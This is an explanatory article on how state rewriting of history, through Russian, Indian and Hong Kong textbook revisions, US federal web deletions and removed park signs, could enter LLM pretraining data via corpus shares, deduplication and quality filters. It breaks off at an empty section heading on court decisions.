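# How government rewriting of history reaches AI training data

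## How a change to the historical record becomes a change in training data

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, learns to write by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. Its answers about a war, a famine or a massacre depend largely on what people have published about the event in web pages, encyclopedias, news, books and teaching material. Governments influence all of these sources. They approve school textbooks, run archives and museums, own news agencies, and in some countries decide which foreign websites people can open. When a government changes what these sources contain about the past, the change can enter the text used to train later models, and then the answers those models give to students and journalists.

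The change can become less or more prominent on its way into training data. A new line in a textbook affects a model only if text containing that line reaches the web, passes the developer's filters, and makes up enough of the material on its subject to influence what the model writes.

### What a pretraining corpus is

A *pretraining corpus* is the large body of text from which a language model first learns, before its developer tunes it to follow instructions. Few leading developers publish theirs, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation, does. *Olmo 3* (2025), its technical report, shows roughly how text gets in. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit regularly collects. Filtering out spam, very short pages and anything not in English cut this to 38.8 billion. Removing identical or nearly identical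 documents (deduplication) left 9.7 billion. The developers then chose how much of each kind of text to use. Ordinary web pages made up 76.1% of the final mix and academic documents 13.6%, and most of the rest was computer code. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 0.04%, from a snapshot (a fixed copy of a changing source) dated March 2023.

The mix of sources varies between developers. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller Chinese and English model whose corpus was about 10% books, encyclopedias, academic papers and scientific material, a share the developers raised late in training. In either case, the model learns from copies, and each copy contains the text as it was on the day it was copied.

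### Revision and distortion

*Historical revision* is any change to the accepted account of the past, whether or not new evidence supports it. It is a normal part of historians' work and doesn't always corrupt the record. In *Historiographic Revision and Revisionism*, the philosopher Aviezer Tucker (2008) gives three ordinary reasons for it. Historians may find new evidence. They may change their minds about what matters, as when twentieth-century totalitarianism led them to re-examine the Anabaptist regime in sixteenth-century Münster. Their values may also change, so that they judge the same events differently. Tucker reserves the word "revisionism" for accounts that are "immune to the effects of new evidence", and his main example is Holocaust denial.

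The word *revisionism* is confusing because many people also use it for respectable critical history. *Revisionism in the Twentieth Century* (2008), an article in *The European Legacy*, argues that conflating such history with denial harms historians and can help deniers. *Distortion* is a safer term for a revision that denies, omits or softens well-documented facts to serve a political aim.

A good example of historical revision comes from nineteenth-century Bohemia, where Czech nationalists treasured a set of supposedly ancient heroic poems. Tomáš Masaryk, who led the Czech national movement and later became Czechoslovakia's first president, helped expose them as forgeries. The accepted account changed because of the evidence, even though the change did some harm to the cause Masaryk led.

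The Soviet account of the Kyshtym disaster is an example of distortion. In 1957, a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals and contaminated the villages around it. Soviet officials said nothing, or called it a small industrial accident, and dismissed reports of radiation as rumours or foreign lies. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, including Kyshtym, and pairs a factual account of each with a documented revisionist one.

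Tucker suggests that an outsider can tell the two apart by looking at who accepts the account and whether they are free to reject it. When a large and varied group of historians agrees without coercion, shared knowledge is a better explanation than shared bias. Bolshevik histories of the revolution, which changed from purge to purge, lacked this kind of agreement because their defenders were either orthodox communists or Soviet subjects under pressure to hold the party line. The test is the same for every form of government, so a ministry in a democracy also fails it if it drops a documented atrocity from the record to protect the nation's pride.

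The test helps least with omissions. A curriculum can't cover everything, and a topic may be dropped because historians now think it less significant, which Tucker counts as legitimate, or because a minister finds it embarrassing. The shortened text can read the same in both cases. A political motive doesn't settle whether an account is legitimate either. The German historian Ernst Nolte presented Nazism partly as a response to Bolshevism, which shifts some of the blame onto the Bolsheviks. Tucker finds the argument weak and morally deviant but still within the bounds of historical scholarship, since Nolte did not deny the evidence for the Holocaust. *Revisionism in the Twentieth Century* expresses more doubt that scholarship has impenetrable boundaries at all. The workable way to check a corpus or a model is to test for particular documented facts, not to judge the general tone of an account.

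### Four ways to change the sources

According to *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021), governments shape large bodies of text by blocking access, deleting messages, adding propaganda, and intimidating people into censoring themselves. To understand how state action affects a corpus, it helps to sort it by what happens to the pages. A state can rewrite them, delete them, add to them in bulk, or block access to a rival source so that it declines. Self-censorship works like deletion before publication.

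When a government rewrites a web page, the new text keeps the page's address, incoming links and reputation. A reader who never saw the earlier version has no reason to suspect that it existed. A missing page is easier to notice than a rewritten one if somebody kept a list of what used to be there.

Adding text in bulk makes one account of history outnumber its rivals without removing them. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed Portal Kombat, a coordinated network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe in several languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the report on a multilingual model, cites the network as a reason for filtering Russian state propaganda out of its training text.

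Blocking a website can change training data without deleting anything from the site, though the change is slower and harder to see in the result. China has blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia on and off for most of its existence, and completely since May 2015. Yang and Roberts cite an estimate that the 2015 block reduced the site's traffic by about 3 million page views a day. Research on a 2005 block found that contributions fell too, even from users who weren't blocked, because having fewer readers gave them less reason to write. Meanwhile, the Chinese company Baidu was building its own encyclopedia, Baidu Baike, which reviews every edit before publication. By 2019 it had 16 million entries, about 16 times as many as Chinese-language Wikipedia. Researchers building Chinese language tools increasingly used Baidu Baike for training text, perhaps because it had so much more of it.

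### Drift

All four operations change the share of a corpus that carries a given account of an event. *Drift* is a change in that share over time. If *S* pages carry the state's account and *I* pages carry independent ones, the state's share is *S* / (*S* + *I*).

Suppose that a corpus holds 1,000 pages on some topic, and 400 of them carry the state's account.

| What happens | State's account | Independent accounts | State's share |
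|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| The state deletes 300 independent pages | 400 | 300 | 57% |
| The state adds 500 pages | 900 | 600 | 60% |
| The state does both | 900 | 300 | 75% |
| The state rewrites 200 independent pages | 600 | 400 | 60% |

Suppose 400 state pages and 600 independent pages cover an event, a ratio of 2 to 3. Deleting 300 independent pages doubles that ratio, which is nearly as much as adding 500 state pages, which multiplies it by 2.25. The two effects compound, so doing both multiplies the ratio by 4.5, to 3 to 1. Rewriting requires changing fewer pages, because each rewrite removes an independent page and adds a state one. Rewriting 200 independent pages has the same effect on the ratio as adding 500 state pages.

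Blocking can also raise the state's share over time by discouraging new writing. Suppose the state's side starts with 400 of 1,000 pages and publishes 500 more over some years. If independent writers publish 750 more in the same period, the state's share stays at 40%. If a block discourages them from publishing those 750, the share rises to 60%. A search for deletions would find nothing, because every page ever published is still online.

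Real corpora show both kinds of movement. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state-media articles from corpora made from Common Crawl. They counted public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, and separated outlets under government editorial control from independent ones. The controlled outlets' share of English-language state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, in two jumps. Around 2016, controlled pages more than doubled while independent pages held steady, which is drift by addition. In late 2024, independent pages fell several-fold while controlled pages changed far less. The second jump resembles a mass deletion, but it probably happened because independent publishers began to block web crawlers, so drift alone does not show that a government did anything.

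These figures depend on which outlets count as controlled. The researchers applied 2025 labels to every year, although some outlets had only just changed category. One was the U.S. Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, which counted as independent until 2024. With 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%. The figures also depend on the denominator. State media of every kind made up only 0.36% of all English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Finally, counting publishers is an imperfect way to measure accounts of the past, because controlled outlets can report events accurately and independent ones can repeat an official line.

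### Why share does not settle the answer

How often each of two competing claims appears in training data affects which one a model favours. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports an experiment that gave existing models further training and varied only how often each of two competing facts appeared. In all nine runs, the models came to favour the fact that appeared more often. But the effect was about ten times as strong in Ministral as in Llama, so the same change in training data could shift two chatbots by very different amounts.

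The effect also isn't proportional to the false account's share of the training data. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that came with both right and wrong solutions. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule and were as common as the right ones, the models showed no preference for the truth. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the models favoured it in 72% of comparisons, and when it supplied 80%, they favoured it in 90%. When the errors were random and as common as the right solutions, the largest of the main models still favoured the right answer. A script that one office writes and many outlets repeat resembles the consistent rule more than it resembles random errors, which is a reason to worry about it. However, these experiments used mathematics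 problems, and Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial models.

The state's share of pages also depends on how thoroughly duplicates are removed. If the 500 added pages in the example are copies of ten articles, thorough deduplication leaves 410 state pages out of 1,010, and the share barely rises from 40%. Less thorough methods leave more copies in. The corpora that Li, Haider and colleagues searched had been deduplicated within each crawl but not across crawls; deduplicating the whole collection would cut their 118 million articles to 58 million. Repetition can also affect a chatbot's answers after training, when it uses retrieval, meaning live search results. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting passages and found that they generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals. Repeating the less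 credible source's claim could reverse this preference.

Filtering can raise or lower the state's share of the training data. *Olmo 3* describes discarding the web pages that scored worst for quality and repeating the best up to seven times. The score came from a classifier trained on sample questions, answers and chats, so it favors a certain kind of writing and cannot check a date or a death toll. If 100 of the 400 state pages appeared seven times each and every other page appeared once, the state's share would rise from 40% to about 63%, even though no state took part in the filtering.

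A text's style can affect which version of events a model favors, even when both versions appear equally often in its training data. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people, wrote contradictory biographies of them in different styles, and trained a model on equal numbers of each. The model preferred the facts from newspaper-style text to those from social-media-style text about 61% of the time. The researchers suggest that models learn which features tend to appear in texts that agree with the rest of the training data. This could favor official accounts, which are usually formal and well spelled, over survivors' forum posts, which may not be.

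State media's share of web pages also varies by language. In the corpora that Li, Haider and colleagues examined, it is 0.2% for Chinese, 7.8% for Belarusian and 17.8% for Uyghur. Well over half of the state media pages in Belarusian and Uyghur come from controlled outlets. The share is also above 6% for Māori and Scottish Gaelic, all of it from independent public broadcasters, so high shares are not limited to authoritarian states. Small languages have few other publishers. If a topic has only 50 pages in a language, 20 of them official, then 25 new official pages would raise the state's share from 40% to 60%. The same increase took 500 new pages in the larger corpus.

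A model can also give an answer that matches neither account. Ortu and colleagues give an example in which a model was asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957 and described a dam breach that never happened.

Developers tune a model after pretraining, which could in principle undo what the model learned from the corpus, but on political questions it mostly seems not to. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared the stances in the training text of three model families with the stances the models expressed on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, and found a strong correlation (r = 0.88). The correlation was already present in most models before tuning and persisted afterwards. This result doesn't show how tuning would affect answers about a disputed massacre. A developer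 who set out to correct answers about one event might well succeed, but someone would first have to notice that those answers had changed.

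## Rewritten school curricula and textbooks

School textbooks are useful for tracking changes in official history because old editions survive in print and anyone can compare them with their replacements. Journalists have done this in Russia, India and Hong Kong, and have recorded the exact wording of many changes. There is far less evidence about how that wording gets onto the web and into a pretraining corpus.

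### Russia

In August 2023, Russia's education minister, Sergey Kravtsov, presented new history textbooks for the last two years of school with Vladimir Medinsky, a co-author of the books and an aide to President Vladimir Putin. The final-year book had completely rewritten chapters on the 1970s to the 2000s and a new one on events since 2014, according to Meduza's *Such unique times are rare in history* (2023). One section covered the "special military operation", the Kremlin's name for its invasion of Ukraine. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Going down in history* (2023) quotes a passage saying that the West's ultimate goal was "to break Russia up and seize control of its resources". Pupils also had to answer a question worded as if Russia had been forced to invade, quoted in The Star's *Kremlin aide rewrites Russian history for a society at war* (2023): "What reasons forced Russia to start the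 Special Military Operation?"

Officials have kept editing the series. In 1654, Cossack leaders in what is now Ukraine accepted the tsar's rule at a meeting in Pereiaslav. In older copies of the textbook, the meeting discussed the "reunification" of the Cossacks' lands with Russia. In the 2026 edition, this is a "voluntary reunification", and the lands now include "Little Russia", an imperial name for much of Ukraine. *В учебниках по истории изменили формулировки об Иване Грозном, холопах и Украине* (Мамаев, 2026), a report for the state broadcaster, gives both versions. Older copies also traced Russia's later civil strife to moral foundations that cracked under Ivan the Terrible. The 2026 edition refers instead to growing discontent among the social estates.

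The 2026 edition for older pupils removed claims that the United States had used "military-terrorist methods" in other countries, replaced several mentions of the US with "the collective West", and added a note on Donald Trump's "positive role". *В новую версию школьного учебника истории внесли «положительную роль» Трампа* (2026), an article on Life.ru, a news site that receives state funding, describes these changes. An official in the presidential administration called the edit a planned update. Relations between the two presidents had changed over the previous year, but the historical evidence about American conduct can hardly have changed so much in that time.

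By November 2026 the single series had replaced more than 80 history textbooks. Коммерсантъ's *Безальтернативная история* ("History without alternatives", 2026) reports that Maxim Kostenko, who heads an institute under the education ministry, said this had ended fragmented teaching and that history shapes pupils' view of the world. The article adds that the books' contents now match the state exams completely. According to Герцен's *Мединский рассказал о новом учебнике истории России* (2025), Medinsky defends the books as simpler, free of distortions and good for exam results.

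A common textbook has practical advantages, especially for pupils who change schools before an exam, but it leaves a teacher who doubts the official account with no approved alternative. *Новый учебник истории России (2023) как инструмент государственной пропаганды* (2025), a scholarly analysis of the final-year book, found that its main narratives match those in pro-government media. In a training corpus, the textbook therefore repeats an account already found on many news pages.

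### India

The National Council of Educational Research and Training (NCERT), an autonomous body under India's central government, sets the syllabus for more than 24,000 schools. In June 2022 it published a list of cuts, called "rationalised content", intended to lighten pupils' workload after the pandemic. When the shortened books reached the shops in 2023, The Indian Express found cuts that were not on the list.

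Some of these concerned the murder of Mahatma Gandhi in 1948. NCERT had removed a passage on how Gandhi's pursuit of Hindu-Muslim unity "provoked Hindu extremists", and another on the government's ban on the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS) after the murder. The RSS is the Hindu nationalist organisation from which the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) grew. The Quint's *NCERT Crackdown on Indian History, Politics* sets out the old and new text. The politics book still introduces the assassin, Nathuram Godse, as "one such extremist", but NCERT removed the mention of Hindu extremists that "such" referred to.

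NCERT made other changes before and after these:

| Textbook | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Class 12 history, 2023 | Godse was "a Brahmin from Pune" and the editor of "an extremist Hindu newspaper" | Godse's name only |
| Class 12 politics, by 2023 | "Anti-Muslim Gujarat riots" | "Gujarat riots" |
| Class 12 politics, 2024 | "Babri Masjid", a mosque that Hindu activists demolished in 1992 | "three-dome structure" |
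| Class 8 social science, 2026 | The nationalist Subhas Chandra Bose sought support from Hitler, a dictator with a "racist Nazi ideology" | Bose "sought support from the anti-British forces" |

The Wire's *Not Declaring Key Deletions on Gandhi, RSS From Textbooks 'Oversight'* reports that NCERT's director, Dinesh Saklani, said that an expert panel had recommended the Gandhi cuts and that their absence from the published list was an "oversight". Saklani gave a different reason for cutting the Gujarat riots of 2002, in which hundreds of Muslims died while Narendra Modi, now prime minister, led the state. *Many riots in the country… mentioning a few selectively not good* (Chopra, Harigovind and colleagues, 2024) quotes him as saying in an interview, "We want to create positive citizens, not violent and depressed individuals."

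Some teachers agree with parts of this. A school principal told the German broadcaster DW that everybody already knows who killed Gandhi, and that the religious details only cause trouble. Others welcomed new material on the Cholas and other southern kingdoms, which older books had neglected in favour of the British Raj. *Omissions and revisions in Modi years*, a survey by The News Minute, includes these teachers' views but concludes that the changes mostly follow the BJP's ideology. That ideology doesn't easily explain why NCERT removed five of the 25 pages in a chapter on the Emergency of 1975, when a Congress government suspended civil liberties, since the BJP often uses the episode against Congress.

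The 2026 Class 8 book shows why it is better to judge each change separately. The earlier edition said Congress leaders accepted the partition of India as "the only way forward". The new one says it is debatable whether partition was the only way, according to The New Indian Express' *Revised NCERT textbook* (2026). Historians can reasonably argue about that. Bose's approach to Hitler, however, is well documented, and a pupil cannot guess it from "anti-British forces". The Supreme Court, not a minister, prompted the revision by objecting to passages about the judiciary, according to The Pioneer's *Revised NCERT Class 8 textbook tweaks partition narrative, drops Hitler references* (2026). NCERT then removed references to the courts' backlog and to corruption allegations, and also made the unrelated changes to history.

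### Hong Kong

Hong Kong's government worked through publishers. In 2020, six of them revised eight sets of textbooks for Liberal Studies, a school subject that encouraged debate about current affairs, after the Education Bureau reviewed them. The review was voluntary, but only reviewed books could join the Bureau's recommended list. The city's largest teachers' union called the arrangement censorship, and some publishers told the union that they had made cuts because of "teaching needs" (Hong Kong Free Press, *Hong Kong teachers union raises concerns over censorship as publishers revise textbooks*, 2020).

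The Standard's *Liberal studies textbook scrubs out voting civil disobedience* reports that one publisher changed "pro-democracy camp" to "non pro-establishment camp", and another replaced "separation of powers" with a phrase about checks and balances. An activist later put old and revised editions online. Hong Kong Free Press' *Activist sets up online archive to highlight political editing* (2020) used these to show that a chart of large protests in mainland China had been cut to half its length.

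Hong Kong's government replaced Liberal Studies with a course called Citizenship and Social Development. Four of the course's new textbooks state that Hong Kong is "not a colony", according to The Standard's *EDB recommended textbooks describe 2019 anti extradition protests as violent terrorist attacks*. The Education Bureau's *Understanding the controversy over whether Hong Kong was a “colony”* (2022) defends this wording on the grounds that Britain obtained the territory through treaties imposed by force, so China never lost sovereignty. It also cites the United Nations' 1972 vote, 99 to 5, to remove Hong Kong from its list of colonial territories.

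The Bureau accepts that Britain exercised "colonial rule" for about 150 years, so its argument is more about a legal label than about what happened. The vote is weaker support than it appears, because the UN could only remove a territory from its list if it had previously listed it. Even so, a textbook that explains both British rule and the sovereignty dispute misleads pupils less than a chart that omits half the protests.

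### Getting onto the web

Textbook wording can reach a corpus directly if a crawler collects the book. NCERT posts its books as PDFs, and the 2026 Russian edition is on a state platform for schools. But many corpora take their text from ordinary web pages. FineWeb, one of the best documented, consists of text extracted from the HTML of pages in 96 Common Crawl snapshots (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*), so PDFs probably contributed little or nothing.

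Indirect routes may matter more. Exam-preparation sites have a strong incentive to follow a textbook that matches the exam, and pupils post model answers to the textbook's questions. A pupil who answers the Russian question about what "forced" the war will usually repeat the premise that something forced it. This is plausible, but the number of such pages in any major corpus is unknown.

Near-identical copies of one textbook also count for less than eighty different books after deduplication, while pupils' paraphrases differ enough to survive it. A page's age matters too, because Penedo and colleagues removed near-copies within each crawl but not between crawls. A page that stayed online through 50 crawls could appear 50 times, while a revised page that had been online for three could appear at most three times. The old wording could therefore outnumber the new for some years after a revision.

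News coverage can increase the number of web pages that carry a sentence deleted from a textbook. The Quint printed the missing Gandhi passages in full, and The News Minute repeated several lines from them, so those sentences may appear on more pages after 2023 than before. Small edits, such as adding "voluntary" to one sentence about 1654, usually attract less attention.

### Filters that favour educational pages

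Penedo and colleagues also built a widely used quality filter for FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb. They first used Meta's language model Llama 3 to score 460,000 random web pages from 0 to 5 on how useful they were for teaching schoolchildren.

Llama awarded the points one at a time. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses the instructions almost unchanged. A page earns its first point for some basic information on an educational topic, a second for dealing with education without closely matching educational standards, and a third for introducing "key concepts relevant to school curricula". The fourth point is for substantial teaching material in a clear style. A Hindi adaptation in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) compares such a page to "a chapter from a textbook", with exercises and solutions. The fifth point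 is for outstanding teaching value, and none of the five depends on whether the page is accurate.

Running Llama on every page would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a much smaller program to imitate its scores. An existing model converts each page into a list of numbers, *x*, and the program calculates

score = *w* · *x* + *b*

where *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *x*, and *b* is a constant. Training on 410,000 of Llama's scores set the weights and the constant. The researchers rounded each result to a whole number and kept pages with 3 or more. This cut FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) to 1.3 trillion. In a similar exercise, *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that only about 10% of random Portuguese pages scored 3 or more.

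Llama did not compare pages with any country's curriculum, so an official account gets no direct advantage. An official account can benefit from looking like teaching material, but so can an independent historian's lesson plan. Penedo and colleagues also found that the filter strongly favoured pages about history, culture and politics, so its mistakes on these subjects matter more.

Style alone can change whether a page passes the FineWeb-Edu filter. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model reword 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% or 7% of the pages passed only after rewording, a large change for a filter that keeps less than a tenth of its text. The researchers also asked people to score 100 pages,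 and their scores averaged 0.77 points below Llama's. These were pages on which rewording made the most difference, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary ones.

The earlier example had 400 official pages and 600 independent ones. If 30% of the official pages pass the filter but only 10% of the independent ones do, 120 official pages and 60 independent ones remain, and the official share rises from 40% to 67%. In general, the filter multiplies the ratio of official to independent pages by the ratio of their pass rates, which is 3 here. The real pass rates for official and independent history are unknown, but researchers could measure them fairly easily because the FineWeb-Edu classifier is public.

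### Synthetic textbooks

Some developers also train models on textbooks that another model wrote. Cosmopedia, which the AI company Hugging Face released in 2024, contains more than 30 million synthetic textbooks, articles and stories. Most of the prompts used to generate them came from web pages, but some came from the outlines of real courses and open textbooks.

If a developer asked a model to write one chapter on each topic in a textbook's table of contents, the synthetic textbook would copy the original's choice of topics but not its sentences. NCERT's 2025 book for Class 7 skips the Delhi Sultanate and the Mughals, so a synthetic version would have no chapter on either. Hong Kong's new course would instead add a topic. Its first lesson plan includes "Hong Kong's return to China", while the old curriculum did not appear to cover the circumstances of the return, according to The Irish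 Times' *China’s push to tame Hong Kong has focused heavily on schools* (2022).

The facts within each chapter would still come from what the model had learned elsewhere. A chapter on Gandhi's murder, for example, might well mention the ban on the RSS. Synthetic textbooks are therefore more likely to reproduce the removal of a whole subject than the removal of a sentence. This is an inference from how developers write the prompts, and no published experiment seems to have tested it on a revised state curriculum. Ortu and colleagues did ask models to write school textbook chapters about contested events, but they tested the models' answers, not the effect of training on such chapters.

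### Exam questions as benchmarks

Developers test models on exam questions, and the results influence which training data they choose. Penedo and colleagues tried several cut-off scores for the FineWeb-Edu filter, which keeps pages that resemble lessons, and chose 3 partly because it gave good results on tests of knowledge and reasoning. With the filter, their model's result rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and university subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a test of school science.

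Testing models on exam questions could favour official history when the questions have official answers. C-Eval, a Chinese-language benchmark that Huang, Bai and colleagues released in 2023, has multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects, including Marxism, Mao Zedong Thought, ideological and moral cultivation, modern Chinese history, and middle-school and high-school politics and history. Each question has one correct option out of four. If the official answer to a question about the past is wrong, a model loses a mark for giving the right one, and a developer trying to raise the score has a reason to prefer a model that gives the official answer.

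These eight subjects make up about 15% of the total, and many of their questions ask for uncontroversial dates or terms. Others ask what a doctrine holds, which a model can report correctly without accepting the doctrine, so the score cannot distinguish knowledge of a doctrine from agreement with it. Historians could usefully mark the questions whose official answers conflict with the evidence, then check whether models with higher overall scores choose more of those answers.

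### Tracing one revision

No published study appears to have traced a textbook revision into training data or a model. Comparing chatbots from before and after a revision would not be enough to show the revision's effect, because newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

A better study would start with a list of facts that a ministry removed from a textbook on a known date and a list of facts that it kept in the same book. The researchers would measure what share of pages about each event mention each fact, in crawls from before and after the revision. Suppose the share falls from 30% to 24% for the removed facts and from 30% to 28% for the kept facts. The general decline accounts for 2 points, which leaves 4 that the revision might explain. Because newspapers reprint famous deletions, the study should include obscure ones. Hong Kong's online archive of old and new editions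 would be a good source.

Even if the researchers found a change in the corpus, they would not know its effect on models. To measure that, they could borrow a method from Penedo and colleagues, who compared filters by training small models that were identical except for their data, and repeated each comparison with a different random start. In a textbook study, the researchers would train one model on the old edition and another on the new one. They would then train a second pair the same way, but add the exam-preparation pages and pupils' answers based on each model's edition. If only the second pair produced different accounts of the event, the pages that copy a textbook would matter more than the textbook itself.

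## Deleted web pages, records and exhibits

Copies of an old textbook remain on shelves after a ministry replaces it, but a web page may exist only on its owner's server. Once the owner deletes the page, readers and web crawlers can find it only if somebody else copied it.

The best-documented deletions are those the US federal government has made since January 2025. Libraries have copied its websites around every presidential election since 2004, so outsiders can list much of what was removed. This is harder in countries where nobody kept copies, so the better documentation doesn't show that the United States is the worst offender.

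### Federal web pages and data

The New York Times counted more than 8,000 pages missing from over a dozen federal websites by 2 February 2025, two weeks after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The pages covered vaccines, veterans' care, hate crimes and scientific research, among other subjects, and few were about history. Agencies later restored some, in several cases because a judge ordered it. Every new administration takes down some of its predecessor's pages, so the count alone doesn't show how unusual this was.

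*Disappearing Data* (2025), a survey by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, shows that agencies deleted a mixture of pages. The Department of Homeland Security removed its page on the climate crisis, but also "Honoring Veterans" and "Securing the Border", which a Trump administration had no obvious reason to suppress. The State Department took down a page on climate policy, though the National Archives keeps a copy of the department's old site online.

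More than 2,000 datasets also disappeared from data.gov, the government's catalogue of open data. The catalogue's total does not reliably show how much was removed. On 6 February it stood at 306,770, a little over 1,000 below its level before the inauguration. By late September it had grown by more than 50,000, but the National Security Archive (2025) compared screenshots and found that thousands of listings from the Interior Department and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had gone. A dataset missing from the catalogue may still be on an agency's own site. Most datasets are tables of numbers, so removing one probably takes little out of a language model's training data besides the page that described it.

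The National Climate Assessments contain far more prose. In them, hundreds of scientists explain the effects of climate change to farmers, businesses and local officials. On 30 June 2025 the government shut the website that housed all five. NASA promised to host them, then said that it had met its legal duty by presenting them to Congress. NOAA's online repository still holds every assessment except the second. The closed site had presented the latest assessments as ordinary web pages, but the repository holds PDFs. Corpora built from HTML, such as FineWeb, leave out PDFs, so a model may not learn from the assessments.

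The Environmental Protection Agency deleted pages more selectively. In August 2025 it removed pages on extreme heat and adapting to a changing climate. In late September, the agency's main pages on climate change and its impacts were still largely the same as before Trump took office.

### The Justice Department and the Capitol attack

In May 2026, the Justice Department removed thousands of pages about the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when Trump's supporters tried to stop Congress from confirming his election defeat. After a Washington Post reporter noticed, the department said it was "stripping DOJ's website of partisan propaganda".

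Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, recovered most of the pages. *The Justice Department Erases History; Lawfare Restores It* (McBrien, Feinberg and Wittes, 2026) explains how. Lawfare used the AI model Claude to write programs that searched the index of the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages. The programs looked for every saved address in the relevant parts of the Justice Department's and FBI's sites, then used keywords to pick out those about the attack, which gave a list of 6,055 pages. For each page, the programs looked for the best copy from before the deletion. This was usually the largest copy, because the Wayback Machine had also saved some pages after the department emptied them.

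Lawfare recovered 5,769 of the 6,055 pages it listed, or 95.3%. The Internet Archive had never saved the other 286. The true recovery rate may be lower, since the team could list only pages whose addresses it could find. It also spot-checked the results instead of reading them all.

At many addresses the server returned an empty page instead of an error message, so a simple search for errors would have missed much of the deletion. Developers discard very short pages when they build a training corpus, so empty pages are left out just as missing ones are.

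The number of deleted pages also overstates how much history they contained. Of the recovered pages, 4,163 are FBI "Wanted" pages for suspects, which the FBI has an ordinary reason to remove once it stops looking for them. Another 387 come from a database of cases. The remaining 1,219 are press releases, which matter more as history. According to McBrien and colleagues, the releases summarised evidence that, in the great majority of cases, prosecutors had proved in court or defendants had admitted. Trump pardoned most of the defendants in January 2025, but a pardon doesn't change the evidence, so deleting the summaries as propaganda distorts the record by omission.

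The deletion will probably affect models' answers about individual defendants more than their answers about the attack. Suppose 1,000 pages describe the attack accurately and 50 deny what happened. Deleting 100 official pages raises the share that deny it only from 4.8% to 5.3%. But suppose four pages describe one defendant's case accurately, two of them official, and a fifth is false. Deleting the official pages raises the false page's share from 20% to 33%. Court documents still exist, but they are harder to find and much harder to read than a press release.

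This case also shows a weakness in counting state-controlled pages to measure drift. When the department deleted text that an earlier administration had published, the current government got the change it wanted, but the state's share of pages about the attack fell.

### Signs in national parks

In March 2025 Trump issued an executive order called "Restoring Truth and Sanity to American History". In it he blamed a "revisionist movement" for replacing facts with ideology, and told the Interior Department to remove from its sites content that would "inappropriately disparage Americans past or living". In May the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, ordered the National Park Service to review its signs and exhibits within 90 days.

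*Inside the National Park Service's slog to rewrite history* (Richards, 2026) describes an internal spreadsheet showing that park staff flagged over 600 items. Officials removed far fewer. *Trump officials removed more than 50 park exhibits because they 'disparaged Americans'* (The Independent, 2026) reports that court filings in June 2026 listed more than 50 exhibits that officials had removed from at least 37 sites, though the list was incomplete. Save Our Signs, a group of librarians, historians and data experts, had documented at least 59 removals or changes.

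Grand Teton National Park took down a sign stating that an explorer had joined a massacre of Piegan Blackfeet people and later boasted about it. Films on labour history were removed from Lowell National Historical Park. The Associated Press (2026) reported that officials at Sunset Crater Volcano removed a sign about bubbles in basalt because a visitor in its photograph held a Pride flag. Some reports of removals were wrong or premature. Park Service leaders told staff at a Georgia monument that a famous photograph of a formerly enslaved man's whipping scars violated Burgum's order, but Interior officials denied ordering its removal, and the photograph stayed.

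The Interior Department argues that displays which "focus solely on challenging aspects of U.S. history" can give visitors an incomplete understanding. It also says some of the missing items were outdated, damaged or inaccurate. The first argument is a better reason to add to a display than to remove facts from it. In Philadelphia, the department both added material and removed facts.

The President's House in Philadelphia marks where George Washington lived as president with nine enslaved people. On 22 January 2026 the Park Service removed its panels about them. The replacements, installed in July, still tell the nine people's stories and add material on abolition and the civil rights movement. But they leave out a map of slave-trade routes, a timeline of slavery and the headline "The Dirty Business of Slavery", according to *Federal government installs reworked panels about slavery at George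 Washington's Philadelphia home* (Williams and Vejpongsa, 2026). The local broadcaster 6abc wrongly reported that the new panels do not mention slavery, in *Third Circuit denies rehearing in Philadelphia's fight over President's House slavery exhibit* (2026). In the same report, a volunteer who reads the old panels aloud to visitors found nothing inaccurate in the new ones but said they played down the tension between slavery and the country's founding.

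Removing a physical sign deletes nothing from the web, so it can't directly change a corpus. It can even lead someone to publish the sign's wording online. Officials removed a sign at Jamaica Bay in New York that described slavery, the killing of Native Americans and the wartime internment of Japanese Americans as wrongs the country should not repeat. The Stanford Center for Racial Justice's *The Battle Over Historical Narratives at Our National Parks* then quoted the sign on a web page that any crawler can collect. The new Philadelphia panels are also online, as images on a Park Service page, but a corpus of ordinary web text would not include wording that appears only in the images.

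### What the courts decided

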